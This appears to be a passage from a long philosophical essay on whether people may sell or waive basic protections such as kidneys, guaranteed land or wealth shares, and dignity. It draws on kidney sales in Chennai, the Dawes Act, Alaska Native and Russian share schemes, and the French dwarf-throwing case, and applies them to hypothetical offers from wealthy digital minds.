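Rippon first made the argument in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *I Don’t Care Too Much for Money, Money Can’t Buy Me Lungs* (2010), where the researcher Katja Grace objected that lenders and landlords consider beforehand whether they will be paid. If tenants could not sell their labour, they could not be forced to work to pay the rent, but landlords would stop renting to them. Similarly, the woman with the $1,000 debt might never have got the loan if her kidney had not backed it. Rippon replied that a ban on one kind of sale would prevent only some bargains, and that protecting people from pressure to sell their organs could be worth losing those bargains.

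Which of them is right depends on whether the extra credit helps borrowers. In the model of bonded labour, banks refused to lend because bondage was on offer. Moneylenders who count kidneys as collateral would lend more, which could carry a family through a bad year. The sellers in Chennai had borrowed, and three quarters of those Goyal surveyed were still in debt or in debt again. That gives little sign of lasting benefit, but nobody compared them with families whom lenders had turned away.

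Sometimes nobody is pressing the seller. The philosopher Sarah McGrath imagines a passing organ-trading ship that offers to rescue a starving person in return for a kidney. The ship did not cause the hunger, no creditor is waiting, and refusing leaves the person no worse off. Schelling, Dworkin and Velleman give no reason to forbid this trade, although Rippon later argued that such a demand can be disrespectful in itself. Bakdash's *Is It Ethical for Patients with Renal Disease to Purchase Kidneys* describes real people closer to this case, including a Nepalese man who sold a kidney to clear his debts and buy land. Still, 96% of the sellers in Goyal's survey were paying off debts, and a lender's response matters most in such cases.

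Radcliffe Richards and colleagues compare banning kidney sales to ending slum life by bulldozing slums. They argue that anyone who wants to protect the poor should remove the poverty or, failing that, regulate the trade. They are right that a ban gives poor people no money. But if Cohen's suspicion about moneylenders is correct, the market was making some people's poverty worse, and a government can fight poverty while banning kidney sales. A guaranteed income would do more than either a ban or a sale for most of the people in these studies, whose $1,000 did not last.

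### Could a regulated market leave out the desperate?

A government could set a high minimum price, which would end the underpayment common in Chennai. But creditors could still demand the money, and a higher price would give them more to collect. Rippon considers limiting sales to people above, say, the 60th percentile of income. He thinks hardly anyone would then sell, because people seldom sell a kidney to pay for a holiday. He adds that payment may discourage donors, because once people can buy a kidney, giving one only saves the patient its price.

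*An Even Fairer Exchange*, a proposal to compensate donors in England, relies on other safeguards. Trained independent assessors would interview every donor, as they do now, and there could be long waiting periods before the operation and again before payment. Delaying payment is a good safeguard because it makes the sale useless to someone who needs money immediately and gives a lender who wants quick repayment less reason to push for it. A lender willing to wait could still advance money against the future payment, so the rules would have to forbid that too.

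The philosopher Luke Semrau raised a more serious objection to Rippon's argument. If all the sellers came from the same population as the patients, about 1 person in 9,000 would need to sell a kidney each year to meet the whole demand. Selling would be too rare for anyone to expect it of a person behind on the rent. In *Organ Markets and Disrespectful Demands* (2017), Rippon conceded that he had overstated how many people such a market would harm.

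He may have conceded slightly too much. At 1 in 9,000 a year, about 1 person in 225 would sell over forty years. If every seller came from the poorest fifth, about 1 in 45 people in that group would sell, enough for many poor people to know a seller. But experience with egg sales supports Semrau. Women in the United States may legally sell their eggs to infertile couples, and Dworkin doubts that they face much social or legal pressure to do so.

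Semrau also distinguishes pressure to sell a kidney from pressure to find money, which a person may choose to relieve by selling a kidney. His example is Ann, who has student loans to repay. She could pawn heirlooms or work in a shop, but prefers to sell a kidney. Nobody seems to have wronged her. Rippon agrees, but says the distinction makes no moral difference when the seller's only other choices are just as bad, such as working in a dangerous sweatshop. He now thinks it is too early to say that states should prohibit organ markets. He claims only that there is a case for prohibition, which evidence about the sellers' alternatives could defeat.

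Damgaard Thaysen and Sønderholm argue that Rippon's reasons would also rule out ordinary jobs. Their example is Miguel, an unemployed man in Acapulco who could work in the fields of California if American law allowed it. Crop workers in the United States had about a 1 in 4,800 chance of dying on the job in 2020, so two years in the fields are riskier than losing a kidney. If Miguel could legally go, officials and relatives at home might stop supporting him until he did. They say Rippon's reasoning implies that immigration officers who keep Miguel out are doing him a favour. Rippon could answer that moving to California is not like having surgery, though his opponents doubt that this difference matters enough.

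They think he has found a real problem, but with the means test, not the kidney market. A bankrupt person cannot keep a Ferrari, and if kidneys could be sold, officials who test people's means could likewise expect them to sell a spare one. This reply is strong for a small, publicly run kidney market in a rich country, where a law could tell courts and welfare offices to ignore unsold organs. Such a law would have done much less in Chennai, where the pressure to sell came from moneylenders and families.

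### An offer open to everyone

Semrau's reassurance depends on the limited number of patients who need a kidney. A rich digital mind that wanted energy, land or votes would have no such limit. It could make the same offer to every human and leave it open permanently, so everyone would have a publicly known price.

If the law let people promise a digital mind lifelong obedience in return for lifelong support, those who refused the bargain could lose their welfare benefits. Welfare offices often refuse benefits to people who turn down a suitable job, and an official could ask why the state should support someone whom a digital mind was willing to support for life. A cash offer could have the same effect through the means test. If benefits go only to people with less than $10,000 in assets, and a digital mind will pay anyone $200,000 to give up their right to vote permanently, an official could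 count the unsold vote as an asset of $200,000. Everyone would then fail the test on the day the offer opened, including people who never replied to it.

Creditors could reason as Cohen thought the moneylenders did, and lend against protections that borrowers had not yet sold. Poorer kidney sellers also got less because they needed the money quickly. A digital mind buying protections might profit from the same urgency, because with access to people's finances it could know exactly how long each of them could wait.

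Relatives might put pressure on someone to accept without saying anything. A man whose mother needs expensive care would know that his family had heard of the offer and, like Velleman's patient, would have to guess what they thought of his refusal. If the buyer were a super-beneficiary, refusing could look selfish as well as imprudent, because the resources that sustain the man would do the buyer far more good. Velleman observes that letting people make a sacrifice is close to asking them for it, which is why we sometimes tell a generous friend that we cannot accept a gift.

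Legal pressure would be the easiest to remove. A state could forbid welfare offices, courts and lenders from taking an unsold floor protection into account. It would also have to shield the proceeds of a sale from creditors, who would otherwise still gain by demanding one. These rules would not stop a disappointed family from pressing a relative to sell. A register of people who do not want to receive offers would not stop them either, because the relative would then have to explain the decision to join it.

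If nobody can sell a kidney, a person under pressure to sell one can truthfully say "I can't" and doesn't have to justify refusing. In Rippon's version of the cashier example, a prominent sign tells robbers that the cashier has no key, because a robber who doesn't believe this will still threaten him. This protection was weak under India's 1994 law, which allowed donations outside the immediate family if a committee approved them. Journalists found in 1997 that sellers could easily pass themselves off as friends, so a moneylender who knew that could go on demanding a kidney.

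Exceptions made for good reasons cause the same trouble. If Feinberg's tribunal could approve sales, it would protect sellers from their own haste, but anyone could then ask a debtor why she had not applied. She might have to apply and fail on purpose, or admit that she didn't want to sell. A ban without exceptions gives people like her an excuse not to sell, but it denies a good bargain to someone like Ann, whom nobody is pressing.

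The drawbacks are more worth accepting for some protections than for others. Rippon remarked in 2010 that it is worse to have to sell the shirt on your back than a second home. Someone who has sold their liberty, or the income they live on, under pressure is much less able to resist the next demand than someone who has sold a luxury.

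## Selling a guaranteed share of land or wealth

The third offer is a lump sum for a person's guaranteed share of income, land or wealth. People would live on this share if wages disappeared, so losing it could be disastrous. But it looks like the easiest part of the floor to sell, because people trade land and company shares every day. The evidence is better than for most of the other offers, since governments have several times divided something valuable among a whole population and then either allowed or prevented sales.

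### How large the shares might be

Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest three minimum levels, and think the case for them gets weaker down the list:

- Everybody gets access to at least a fantastically good life, with the option of developing beyond the human form.
- Everybody gets at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, assuming that no extraterrestrials have a claim to them.
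- The humans who already exist when digital minds arrive control a significant fraction of all accessible resources and wealth, perhaps 10%, with a broad distribution.

If a few billion galaxies are within reach and each holds about a hundred billion stars, a quadrillionth share would give each person several hundred thousand stars. Eight billion such shares would take only 0.0008% of the total. The 10% for existing humanity is 12,500 times that amount, and a thousand times the 0.01% in Division C.

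Bostrom and Shulman do not discuss whether people may sell these shares, and the answer could differ for each. The quadrillionth share looks most like ordinary property, since it is a fixed quantity that belongs to one person. Access to a good life is an outcome, so if someone sells whatever provides it, the state must either provide it again or let them fall below the minimum. The 10% has to stay in human hands and widely spread, so selling it to digital minds would eventually break the guarantee, as would selling it to a few rich humans.

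### Who would hold the AI companies' shares

Proposals to share the wealth from AI have multiplied since 2025. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank them by how much control they give citizens over the capital that produces the income. With a basic income, citizens control that capital only by voting for the government that taxes it. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and pays out the dividends, so citizens also have indirect control through the state's shareholder votes. Universal basic capital gives each person assets of their own, such as shares in AI firms, and possibly the votes that come with them.

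Under most of the prominent American plans, a public fund would hold the shares. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of 2026, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. According to the bill's summary, the fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion, and a 5% dividend could pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, seeded partly by AI companies, that would pay its returns directly to citizens. In *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches*, the investor Scott Stanford complains that all these proposals end with the government holding the equity.

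Under such plans citizens have no shares to sell, but they could still sell their right to future payments unless the law stopped them. The summary of Sanders's bill includes no rule on this, but Altman (2021) proposed one. His fund, financed by taxes on companies and land, would send every adult American dollars and company shares each year. People could spend the money as they liked, but could not sell, pledge or borrow against future payments, because otherwise the fund would not solve the problem of sharing wealth fairly over time. According to TechSpot, he later suggested that everyone might instead get a slice of an AI model's computing power, which they could use, donate or resell. The two ideas are compatible, because people could be allowed to resell this year's slice but not next year's.

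Other designs only delay the sale. Gardels's *Address 'Affordability' By Spreading AI Wealth Around* describes an idea from a meeting with technology executives in which every adult American who votes would get an account invested across the stock market and locked for at least 20 years. After that, the holder could presumably withdraw everything and sell it, perhaps to a buyer who was already waiting.

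Trammell and Ho ask why a state should give people capital rather than cash, which they could use to buy capital if they wanted it. One of their answers is that people may save too little because they are used to a world in which they can live by working. Another is that if a few owners control most of the capital, they may gain dangerous political power, so each person who holds a share helps protect everyone else. On the first argument, a person who sells their share may be making a mistake. The second would justify limits on selling even if every seller were wise.

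### The land that tribes lost

In 1887 the US Congress passed the General Allotment Act, usually called the Dawes Act, which let the president break up reservations that Native American tribes held in common. The act originally gave the head of a family 160 acres, a single adult or an orphan 80, and any other child 40. Plots were larger where the land was fit only for grazing. Some supporters believed that private farms would help Native Americans prosper, and others wanted the land that would be left over.

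The act declared the new owners "incompetent" to manage their land, and the federal government kept the legal title in trust for them, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*. The owners could use their plots but could not sell or lease them without federal approval. After 25 years they were to receive full title, including the right to sell.

Congress soon allowed earlier sales. A 1902 law let heirs sell inherited plots with federal approval, and the Burke Act of 1906 let the Secretary of the Interior grant full title early to anyone he judged competent. *The Effect of Land Allotment on Native American Households* (Dippel and Frye, 2019) describes how the policy encouraged families to prove their competence. From 1917, officials also gave full title to many people who had never asked for it, including adults with less than half Native ancestry. They issued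 about 17,000 titles between 1917 and 1920, compared with about 10,000 in the previous decade.

Native American land shrank from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy. Federal figures from 1934 show roughly how the 90 million acres went:

| Land lost | Million acres | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| "Surplus" land left over after allotment | 60 | Congress, sometimes with a tribe's agreement |
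| Plots with full title | 23 | Owners, or lenders and counties collecting debts and taxes |
| Plots still in trust, including inherited ones | 7 | Owners or heirs, with federal approval |

Two thirds of the loss therefore did not result from individual choice. The government declared land surplus when there was more than the allotment formula required, then opened most of it to settlers. The Dawes Act required a tribe to agree before the government bought its surplus. But in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that Congress could dispose of tribal land without consent, even though the treaty in that case required the signatures of three quarters of the tribes' adult men.

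The remaining third is also a poor guide to what people would freely sell. Land in trust was exempt from state and county taxes, but land with full title was not, so someone given an unwanted title owed tax every year. If they had no cash to pay it, the county could sell the farm. Owners could also lose the land to a lender if they mortgaged it. The 1934 figures do not separate these foreclosures from ordinary sales. In 1927 Congress allowed officials to cancel titles issued without the owner's consent, but only if the owner had not already sold or mortgaged the land.

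The government took most of the land lost through allotment, and it left much of the rest vulnerable by making it taxable and open to seizure. Some owners did sell too cheaply, as accounts of allotment often emphasize, and buyers cheated many of them. Creditors could press a kidney seller in Chennai only through threats and debt, but a county could take a farm for unpaid taxes. If a material share becomes ordinary property, the law has to specify who else may claim it, because refusing to sell may not be enough to keep it.

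### Neighbours who did not sell

Sales also harmed families who kept their land. On the dry plains, 160 acres could not support many cattle, so ranchers had to move herds across a large area. Once settlers owned the plots in between, Native families had to lease those plots, go around them or give up ranching. Reservations became checkerboards of land held in trust and land owned outright, with different laws for each.

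*Brendale v. Confederated Tribes and Bands of the Yakima Indian Nation* (1989) shows what this did to a whole community. The tribe wanted to decide what landowners could build anywhere on its reservation in Washington State. In one part, about 3% of the land was under full title and the rest was still in trust, and the Supreme Court let the tribe control building there even by owners who were not members. In the other part, individual sales had together put almost half the land under full title, and the Court ruled that the tribe had lost the power to control building by nonmember owners.

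Selling land to outsiders need not have this effect. If a French company buys a farm in Kansas, Kansas can still tax the farm and restrict building on it. The tribe lost authority because American courts had tied its power over outsiders partly to who owned the land. A state that let humans sell their shares to digital minds could avoid that particular harm by keeping full authority over whatever the buyers acquired.

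Company shares are harder to protect in this way, because control normally comes with ownership. Suppose 1,000 people each own one voting share in their electricity company, and 501 of them sell to the same digital mind. The other 499 still have their shares, but the buyer can now choose the directors and decide whether to pay any dividend. Buying shares has given it the same control it could have gained by buying votes in an election. Giving people shares without votes would prevent this, but it would also remove the protection that Trammell and Ho hope wide ownership will provide.

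### Alaska's shares and Russia's vouchers

In Alaska, Congress tried to avoid repeating allotment. The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 ended Native claims to most of the state in return for about 44 million acres and $962.5 million. The land went to new regional and village companies, and eligible people received shares in them, typically 100 each in a regional company. They could not sell those shares for 20 years.

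As the end of the ban approached, many shareholders feared that outsiders would buy the companies and gain control of the land. In early 1988 Congress changed the law so that the ban would continue unless a company's shareholders voted to end it. The regional companies have kept it. Shareholders can still leave their shares to heirs or give them to close relatives.

The ban kept ownership in Native hands but did not guarantee an income. Some companies did well, while others lost heavily, and the regional company for the Bering Strait went bankrupt in 1986. Congress had reduced these differences by requiring regional companies to share 70% of their timber and mineral revenue with one another. The original grant also left out everyone born after the act became law. They could inherit shares, but could receive new ones only if a company's shareholders agreed to issue them. The 1988 changes made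 this easier. A floor must cover people not yet born, and a fixed stock of shares does not do that unless new shares are issued to them.

Russia, by contrast, allowed people to sell their share. Between October 1992 and the middle of 1994, nearly every citizen, including children, received a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. Holders could exchange it for shares in state companies, hand it to an investment fund or sell it for cash. Prices had risen about 26-fold during 1992, destroying many people's savings, so cash was attractive. A voucher sold for about $4 to $20, depending on the month, so a family of four that sold all its vouchers got at most about $80 for its portion of Russian industry.

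The buyers may have paid so little partly because nobody knew whether the state would respect the new property rights or whether managers would steal the profits. Those fears were often justified. Some investment funds collapsed or disappeared with people's vouchers, and many managers paid outside shareholders nothing or shrank their stakes by issuing new shares. Many people who refused to sell ended up with no more than those who took the cash. The largest fortunes came from government deals separate from the vouchers, which gave a few bankers control of major oil and metal companies from 1995.

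A ban on selling would have done little for most Russians, because their shares gave them no reliable income to protect. Alaska's shareholders had courts that would enforce their rights, and their companies' undeveloped land was specially protected from taxes and creditors. The different resale rules probably mattered, but so did most other differences between the two programmes.

### The price of land that nobody can sell

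Trust land in the United States offers some of the best evidence against sale bans. When Congress stopped allotment in 1934, it kept the remaining plots in trust, while plots that had already received full title could still be sold. Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2020), in *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, used satellite images to compare neighbouring plots of each kind decades later. Land with full title was 13% more likely to be developed and had 35% more of its area under cultivation. The UCLA Anderson Review reports that, based on the study's findings, Native American households are missing out on billions of dollars in land wealth.

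A ban on selling land makes it harder for owners to borrow against it to build a house or buy equipment, because a lender cannot take over land that its owner has no right to transfer. Dippel and colleagues also point out that trust land often ends up divided among many heirs. If each owner leaves their share to four children, a plot has 4 owners after one generation, 16 after two and 256 after four. With that many part-owners, they may never find one another, let alone agree on what to plant.

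These results are hard to dismiss, because comparing neighbouring plots removes most differences in soil, rainfall and distance from towns. But the plots that received full title early may have belonged to better farmers or been more attractive from the start. Leases and other transactions on trust land also need federal approval, so some of the gap may come from that requirement rather than the ban on selling.

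A larger difficulty is that the study compares how much people use the land, not how well the original owners' families live, which makes it hard to judge what a ban does for the people it is supposed to protect. A family that lost its farm to the county in 1920 gains nothing if someone else now grows more wheat on it. A saleable plot can be more productive because it has passed to a richer owner.

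Some of the loss also comes from inheritance rules that a state could change. VoxEU cites a 1980 estimate that half of all Black-owned land in the rural American South was tied up among heirs, although no law there banned its owners from selling. A state can also loosen a ban without opening the market to everyone. Between 2012 and 2022, as part of a legal settlement, the US government spent about $1.7 billion buying fractional interests in trust plots from people who wanted to sell, then transferred the land to the tribes. The plots became easier to use, and no outsider gained any land.

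A ban on selling shares in a large fund would avoid most of the inefficiency of a ban on selling land. A field that its owner cannot sell may lie idle because the person who could farm it cannot buy it. A fund's managers, however, can still move money from a failing company to a better one, because the ban applies only to people's shares in the fund. Holders would still be unable to trade a lifetime of payments for a lump sum to pay for a house, a business or an expensive treatment.

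### A lump sum or an income for life

Altman estimated that his fund could pay each adult about $13,500 a year within a decade. Suppose a digital mind offers to buy that income from a woman who expects to live another fifty years. If the buyer could earn 5% a year elsewhere, the payments are worth about $246,000 to it today. She has urgent debts and would give up $1.20 next year for a dollar now, so to her they are worth about $67,000. Any price in between leaves both better off by their own reckoning.

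Most of that difference comes from her urgency. A stream of dollars is worth no more to a digital mind than any other investment with the same return, so the only reason to buy from her in particular is that she will sell it cheaply. Selling energy is different, because the energy itself may be worth more to the digital mind.

The sale also affects people who took no part in it. Suppose the state gives anyone with no income $10,000 a year so that they don't starve. The woman then loses only $3,500 a year by selling. Even if she is as patient as the buyer, that loss is worth about $64,000 to her, so she may sensibly accept $70,000. She gains about $6,000 and the buyer gains about $176,000. The sale creates no wealth, so both gains come from taxpayers, who pay about $183,000 to support her. This can happen even if neither the woman nor the buyer makes a mistake.

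A state could avoid this by refusing to help people who have sold, but then it would no longer guarantee everyone a minimum. It could charge the buyer for supporting the seller, which would remove most of the profit and probably most of the sales. Or it could make the income unsaleable, as Altman suggests. The United States already stops people from borrowing against their Social Security pensions, as Trammell and Ho point out. Such a rule has to cover lenders and courts as well as buyers, because otherwise someone could borrow against the income, default, and lose it.

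When the share consists of energy, people can get nearly all the gain from trade without selling the entitlement. Suppose the share gives each person 10,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a month, and someone needs only 1,000. They can sell the other 9,000 to a digital mind for as much as it will pay, and do the same the next month. If they regret a sale, they have lost only one month's surplus.

This arrangement still denies people a large sum at once, which matters to someone with a sick child or a good idea for a business. A state could allow them to sell never more than, say, one year's surplus in advance. A year of Altman's payments would raise up to $13,500, which would cover some emergencies but fall far short of what larger ones require. For those, insurance or free medical care would be better than letting people risk their only income.

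An income that nobody can sell is also only as safe as whoever pays it. Congress took more tribal land than all the buyers and creditors combined. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars and expropriations continue at their historical rate, but sped up to match digital minds, a human would have to live through an implausibly large number of them in one lifetime. Trammell and Ho describe an extreme response, in which citizens own pieces of equipment that they can shut down, much as workers can strike. They acknowledge that this would carry immense risks if done badly. It would also give people little protection if they could sell their power to shut the equipment down.

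It also matters whether the guaranteed income is paid in money or in a resource such as electricity. At 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, $13,500 buys 90,000 kilowatt-hours. If digital minds bid the price up tenfold, it buys 9,000. A person guaranteed a fixed sum of money could then become unable to heat their home, while a person guaranteed the electricity itself could sell it for more.

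## Being thrown for pay, and dignity as a reason against waivers

Some bargains seem to involve everyone of the same kind as the person who signs, whereas selling a month's spare electricity implies nothing about what human beings are worth. In the best-known legal case, a Frenchman let strangers throw him across a discotheque. He was willing, well paid and padded, but France's highest administrative court still let mayors stop the shows because it thought the shows violated human dignity.

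### Manuel Wackenheim's job

In July 1991, Manuel Wackenheim, a man with dwarfism, began appearing in "dwarf-throwing" shows that a company called Fun-Productions staged in discotheques. Customers threw him as far as they could onto an air bed. Frydman's *L'atteinte à la dignité de la personne humaine* (1995), an independent opinion that a member of the court wrote for its judges, describes more or less drunk customers picking the performer up by a handle, like a suitcase.

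On 25 October 1991 the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town near Paris, banned a show planned for that day. A month later the interior minister urged mayors everywhere to do the same, and Aix-en-Provence issued its own ban in January 1992. Wackenheim and the company challenged both bans and at first won. The court in Versailles held that a town could not ban even a degrading show unless particular local circumstances justified it. The court in Marseille held that this show did not offend human dignity.

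The Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, reversed both judgments in October 1995. French mayors may act to protect public order, which traditionally meant safety, tranquillity and public health. In *Commune de Morsang-sur-Orge* (1995), the court held that public order also includes respect for human dignity. It reasoned that the show violated dignity by its very object because it used a disabled person, presented as disabled, as a projectile, even though he took part freely, for pay and with safety measures in place.

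The ruling goes further than any argument against slavery contracts. Wackenheim had made at most a revocable waiver, since he could have stopped on any evening. The ruling also did not depend on his being paid, so a mayor could presumably have banned an unpaid show too. Kidneys are market-inalienable in many countries, meaning that people may donate one but not sell it. But on the court's reasoning, Wackenheim could not give up this protection even for one unpaid evening.

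He then complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002), the Committee dismissed most of his complaints without deciding them, in one instance because he had never raised the point in a French court. It did consider whether the ban discriminated against people with dwarfism, the only people it covered. It found an objective reason for the difference, because nobody else could be thrown. It also accepted that France needed the ban to protect public order, including human dignity. It added that other activities might deserve a ban on similar grounds, but that this did not make this ban discriminatory.

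The Committee's explanation is hard to reconcile with the French one. Frydman thought the performer's low weight was a minor part of the attraction, because the advertising played on the audience's interest in physical abnormality. If so, the show was degrading because the organisers chose him for his dwarfism. The Committee explained the choice by who could physically be thrown.

### "Dignity consists in having a job"

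Before the shows, Wackenheim was lonely and unemployed. The work gave him a troupe to belong to, 20,000 francs a month (about €3,000 at the later conversion rate) and, by his own account, his first real ambitions. After the 1995 ruling, the company gave up the business and nobody else hired him. He told the UN Committee that there was no work for dwarves in France, that the ban was itself an affront to his dignity, and that "dignity consists in having a job". His lawyer asked whether mayors would now be censors of public morality and courts would rule on citizens' happiness.

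Frydman found the argument morally embarrassing. He noted that the minister whose instructions had helped to end Wackenheim's job could hardly offer him one in the police, which had a minimum height. But he advised the court to reject the argument. He thought dignity was absolute and could not vary with each person's opinion of it, and he pointed out that a victim's consent does not excuse a violent crime. He thought the wage made matters worse, because dignity should stay outside commerce. He also found it shocking to let one man's gain outweigh the humiliation of a whole community. The national association of people of short stature had condemned the shows and said the public would protest unanimously if anyone treated an animal that way.

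Frydman's comparison of the ban to compulsory seat belts is weak, because a seat belt protects the driver's body, and he had himself dismissed the physical risk as a ground for the ban. The appeal to the community is stronger, but if the ban protected the standing of everyone with dwarfism, one man bore nearly all of the burden. A state that takes away someone's living for such a reason has a strong duty to help him find another. A guaranteed income would replace his wages, but not his place in the troupe or his ambitions.

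### Why the protection might not be one person's to waive

Frydman's point about the community applies more generally. When a society forbids anyone to own a human being, or to use one as a projectile, it protects each person and also declares how all human beings must be treated. Someone who waives their own protection seems to withdraw that declaration for everyone else. They have no authority to do that, just as one co-owner of a house cannot sell the whole house.

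The idea owes much to Immanuel Kant, who held that everything has either a price, and so can be replaced by something of equal value, or a dignity, which has no equivalent. Hanna and Kazim (2021), in *Philosophical foundations for digital ethics and AI Ethics*, develop this into a duty not to treat anyone, oneself included, merely as a means. On such a view, a generous offer for a person's liberty is no better than a low one, because no sum is enough. This matters when the buyer may be a digital mind vastly richer than any human.

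Hanna and Kazim compare dignity to an infinite number, which no finite price can reach. They also say that two people have twice the value of one, as if this followed from the arithmetic of infinite numbers. However, twice an infinite number is the same number. The comparison explains why nobody could buy a person's dignity, but it gives no way to weigh one person against two.

Velleman, the critic of a right to die, makes the argument about insult most clearly. His *A Right of Self-Termination?* (1999) begins with a dinner he attended while having chemotherapy. The host, who didn't know about the illness, waved a cigarette and defended his own right to choose a shorter life with smoking over a longer one without it. Velleman was surprised to feel insulted. He compares the feeling to hearing an anti-Semitic remark about somebody else from a speaker who doesn't know that he, too, is a Jew.

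Velleman argues that what is good for a person matters only if the person matters. A smoker who weighs his pleasure against years of life is weighing benefits to himself, which would be worth nothing if he were worth nothing. His own value therefore can't be one more benefit to weigh. Velleman thinks we should usually trust people about whether their lives are going well, because they are the ones living them. But he sees no reason to trust them more than anybody else about whether they have value as persons. That value belongs to each person as "one of us", so the host belittled his guest as well as himself by treating it as something to trade.

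Velleman doesn't snatch cigarettes from people's mouths, and he is unsure whether he would use force to prevent a suicide he thinks wrong. He is surer that it is wrong to help or encourage such choices, and he condemns the tobacco industry for doing so. His argument therefore counts more clearly against buyers than against sellers. The French authorities made a similar distinction. The mayors banned events without punishing Wackenheim, and the Conseil d'État ordered the company, but not him, to pay the town's legal costs. A digital mind that offered money for a person's liberty would be in the same position as the tobacco industry.

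Velleman's argument applies less clearly to Wackenheim. A man can risk or lend his body for a living without thinking himself worthless, as stuntmen do, and Wackenheim said the work had given him self-respect. Velleman objects to trading oneself for benefits, and whether being thrown for pay amounts to that depends on what the throwing means.

### Is the insult only a custom?

The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski think that such meanings are conventions, and that a culture should give them up if they do too much harm. Brennan summarises their case in *Markets without Symbolic Limits* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2015). People once had symbolic objections to life insurance and anaesthetics, and later dropped them. He argues that if, by some freak of physics, an infant died whenever anyone said "Some things have a dignity, not a price!", we should stop saying it. Likewise, if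 a market in kidneys would save many lives and the only objection is that it expresses disrespect for the body, people should stop seeing the market as disrespectful.

By this reasoning, the public could have learned to see Wackenheim as a stunt performer and let him keep his job. Frydman refused to compare him with a circus's human cannonball, partly because customers did the throwing. That is a reason to reform the show, for instance by using trained throwers and different posters, but the court upheld a ban.

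Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, grants that the symbolism of markets varies between cultures and matters less than the benefits of trade, but argues that many expressive objections are about attitudes embodied in a sale that are wrong whatever the local symbols. A customer who enjoys handling a disabled man like luggage shows contempt in any culture. This is the better defence of the French ruling, though it depends on what the customers felt. Frydman inferred their contempt from the setting and the advertisements, and thought most of them were unaware of it.

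*Impure Semiotic Objections to Markets* points to a different reply, that the message a sale sends may cause or amount to a further wrong. If the shows had made drunk strangers more likely to grab people with dwarfism in the street, that would be a good reason for a ban. It would also be an ordinary argument about harm, which someone could test by counting assaults before and after.

Velleman's dignity argument doesn't need any such finding. It would be no stronger or weaker if the shows made nobody poorer or less safe, and if nobody felt pressed to take part because the option existed, as people with two kidneys may where kidneys are for sale. The dignity argument could therefore become important later, if digital minds set the going wage and the argument from competing workers no longer applies. But evidence about wages couldn't settle whether the dignity argument is right.

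Hurt feelings are not enough to justify a ban, because any group could then forbid its members whatever embarrassed the others. Frydman rejected public indignation as a ground for the ban, because pressure groups would otherwise decide what people may watch. The judges had to find that the show itself was degrading, and the court in Marseille had looked at the same facts and found that it wasn't.

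Judgments of this kind also change. In 1924 the Conseil d'État let a mayor ban a boxing match as brutal and contrary to "moral hygiene". Frydman thought that the French of a century earlier had been more shocked by erotic shows than by the display of people with deformities, and that this had since reversed. He expected the judges to keep the idea of dignity narrow. According to the textbook *L'essentiel du droit administratif général*, they relied on it again in 2014, in a disputed order against a show by the comedian Dieudonné. A protection that rests only on dignity can therefore change with the views of whoever decides what is degrading.

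### When the buyer claims a higher rank

Frydman believed that the shows appealed to an obscure feeling that some people are second-class because of their bodies. None of the parties defended that idea in court. But a digital mind might openly claim the higher moral status of a super-patient, and some philosophers might agree. A person who signed their vote over to it could then seem to concede that all humans have lower status.

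The American philosopher Allen Buchanan would not concede that greater abilities could give digital minds a higher status than humans. He treats personhood as a threshold. Beings that can give one another reasons and answer for what they do are persons, and all persons have the same status, however far their abilities exceed the minimum. A digital mind that reasoned a thousand times better than a human might be more admirable, but it would not have a higher status.

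On this view there is no lower rank, so a waiver can't confirm one, and low rank can't make the waiver easier to accept. Signing a contract doesn't remove the ability to reason. The waiver is still an insult. If digital minds are persons, they are among Velleman's "us", so a human who sells their liberty belittles digital minds too. A digital buyer would deny that the seller has the value the buyer claims for itself. By the same reasoning, humans could take offence at a digital servant whose designers had taught it to undervalue itself. Hanna and Kazim would not go this far, because they think that only living organisms can be persons. For them, a human who deferred to a machine would be deferring to a tool.

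The weak point is the assumption of a single threshold for full status. Terrill (2021) argues in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* that if humans have a higher status than animals because our minds are more sophisticated, beings with far more sophisticated minds should have a higher status than ours. If there is no status above full status, humans would drop to the partial status that many people now give animals, and sacrificing humans for others would be easier to justify. Buchanan can answer that the capacity to be held to account does not come in degrees, and that humans have it. Terrill responds by proposing stronger protections for beings with lower status, which is close to what a floor protection does.

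On a graded view, there may be no highest moral status. Kagan (2019), in *How to count animals, more or less*, ranks beings by their psychological capacities, which leaves room above humans for super-patients. But a waiver would not confirm that humans rank lower, since signing one doesn't change anyone's capacities. The price paid for a waiver wouldn't confirm it either, since poorer kidney sellers in Chennai got less than others, and it would be absurd to conclude that they mattered less.

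Rank could still affect how an impartial observer judges a waiver. Suppose a woman gives up a protection for nothing, and as a result she loses 50 units of well-being and a digital mind gains 20. If both count equally, the gift makes the world worse by 30. If the digital mind counts ten times as much, its gain is worth 200, and the gift makes the world better by 150. The woman would then face a strong moral appeal to give. But the same calculation would justify taking the protection without asking her, which a floor exists to prevent. Anyone who accepts the floor has therefore already decided that this calculation isn't decisive.

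Lower rank could even make a waiver harder to accept, but it need not invalidate one, because what matters is whether the person understands the particular bargain. If humans stood to super-patients as dogs stand to us, a conscientious super-patient might distrust a human signature, since nobody treats a dog's obedience as consent to a dangerous experiment. But a human may understand the bargain perfectly well however clever the buyer is. The gap in ability gives the buyer a heavier duty to explain, and gives a state reason to check that it did.

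The expressive argument fares worse on the graded view than on Buchanan's. If digital minds really did rank higher, a human who said so would be telling the truth, and it is hard to see how that would insult anyone. Velleman couldn't simply add ranks to his own theory, because he thinks that treating dignity as a matter of degree makes it an ordinary good. Status might also differ among humans, a difficulty Jeff Sebo raises in a review of Kagan's book, *How to Count Animals, more or less, by Shelly Kagan* (2019). In that case humans would have no common standing for one of them to betray.

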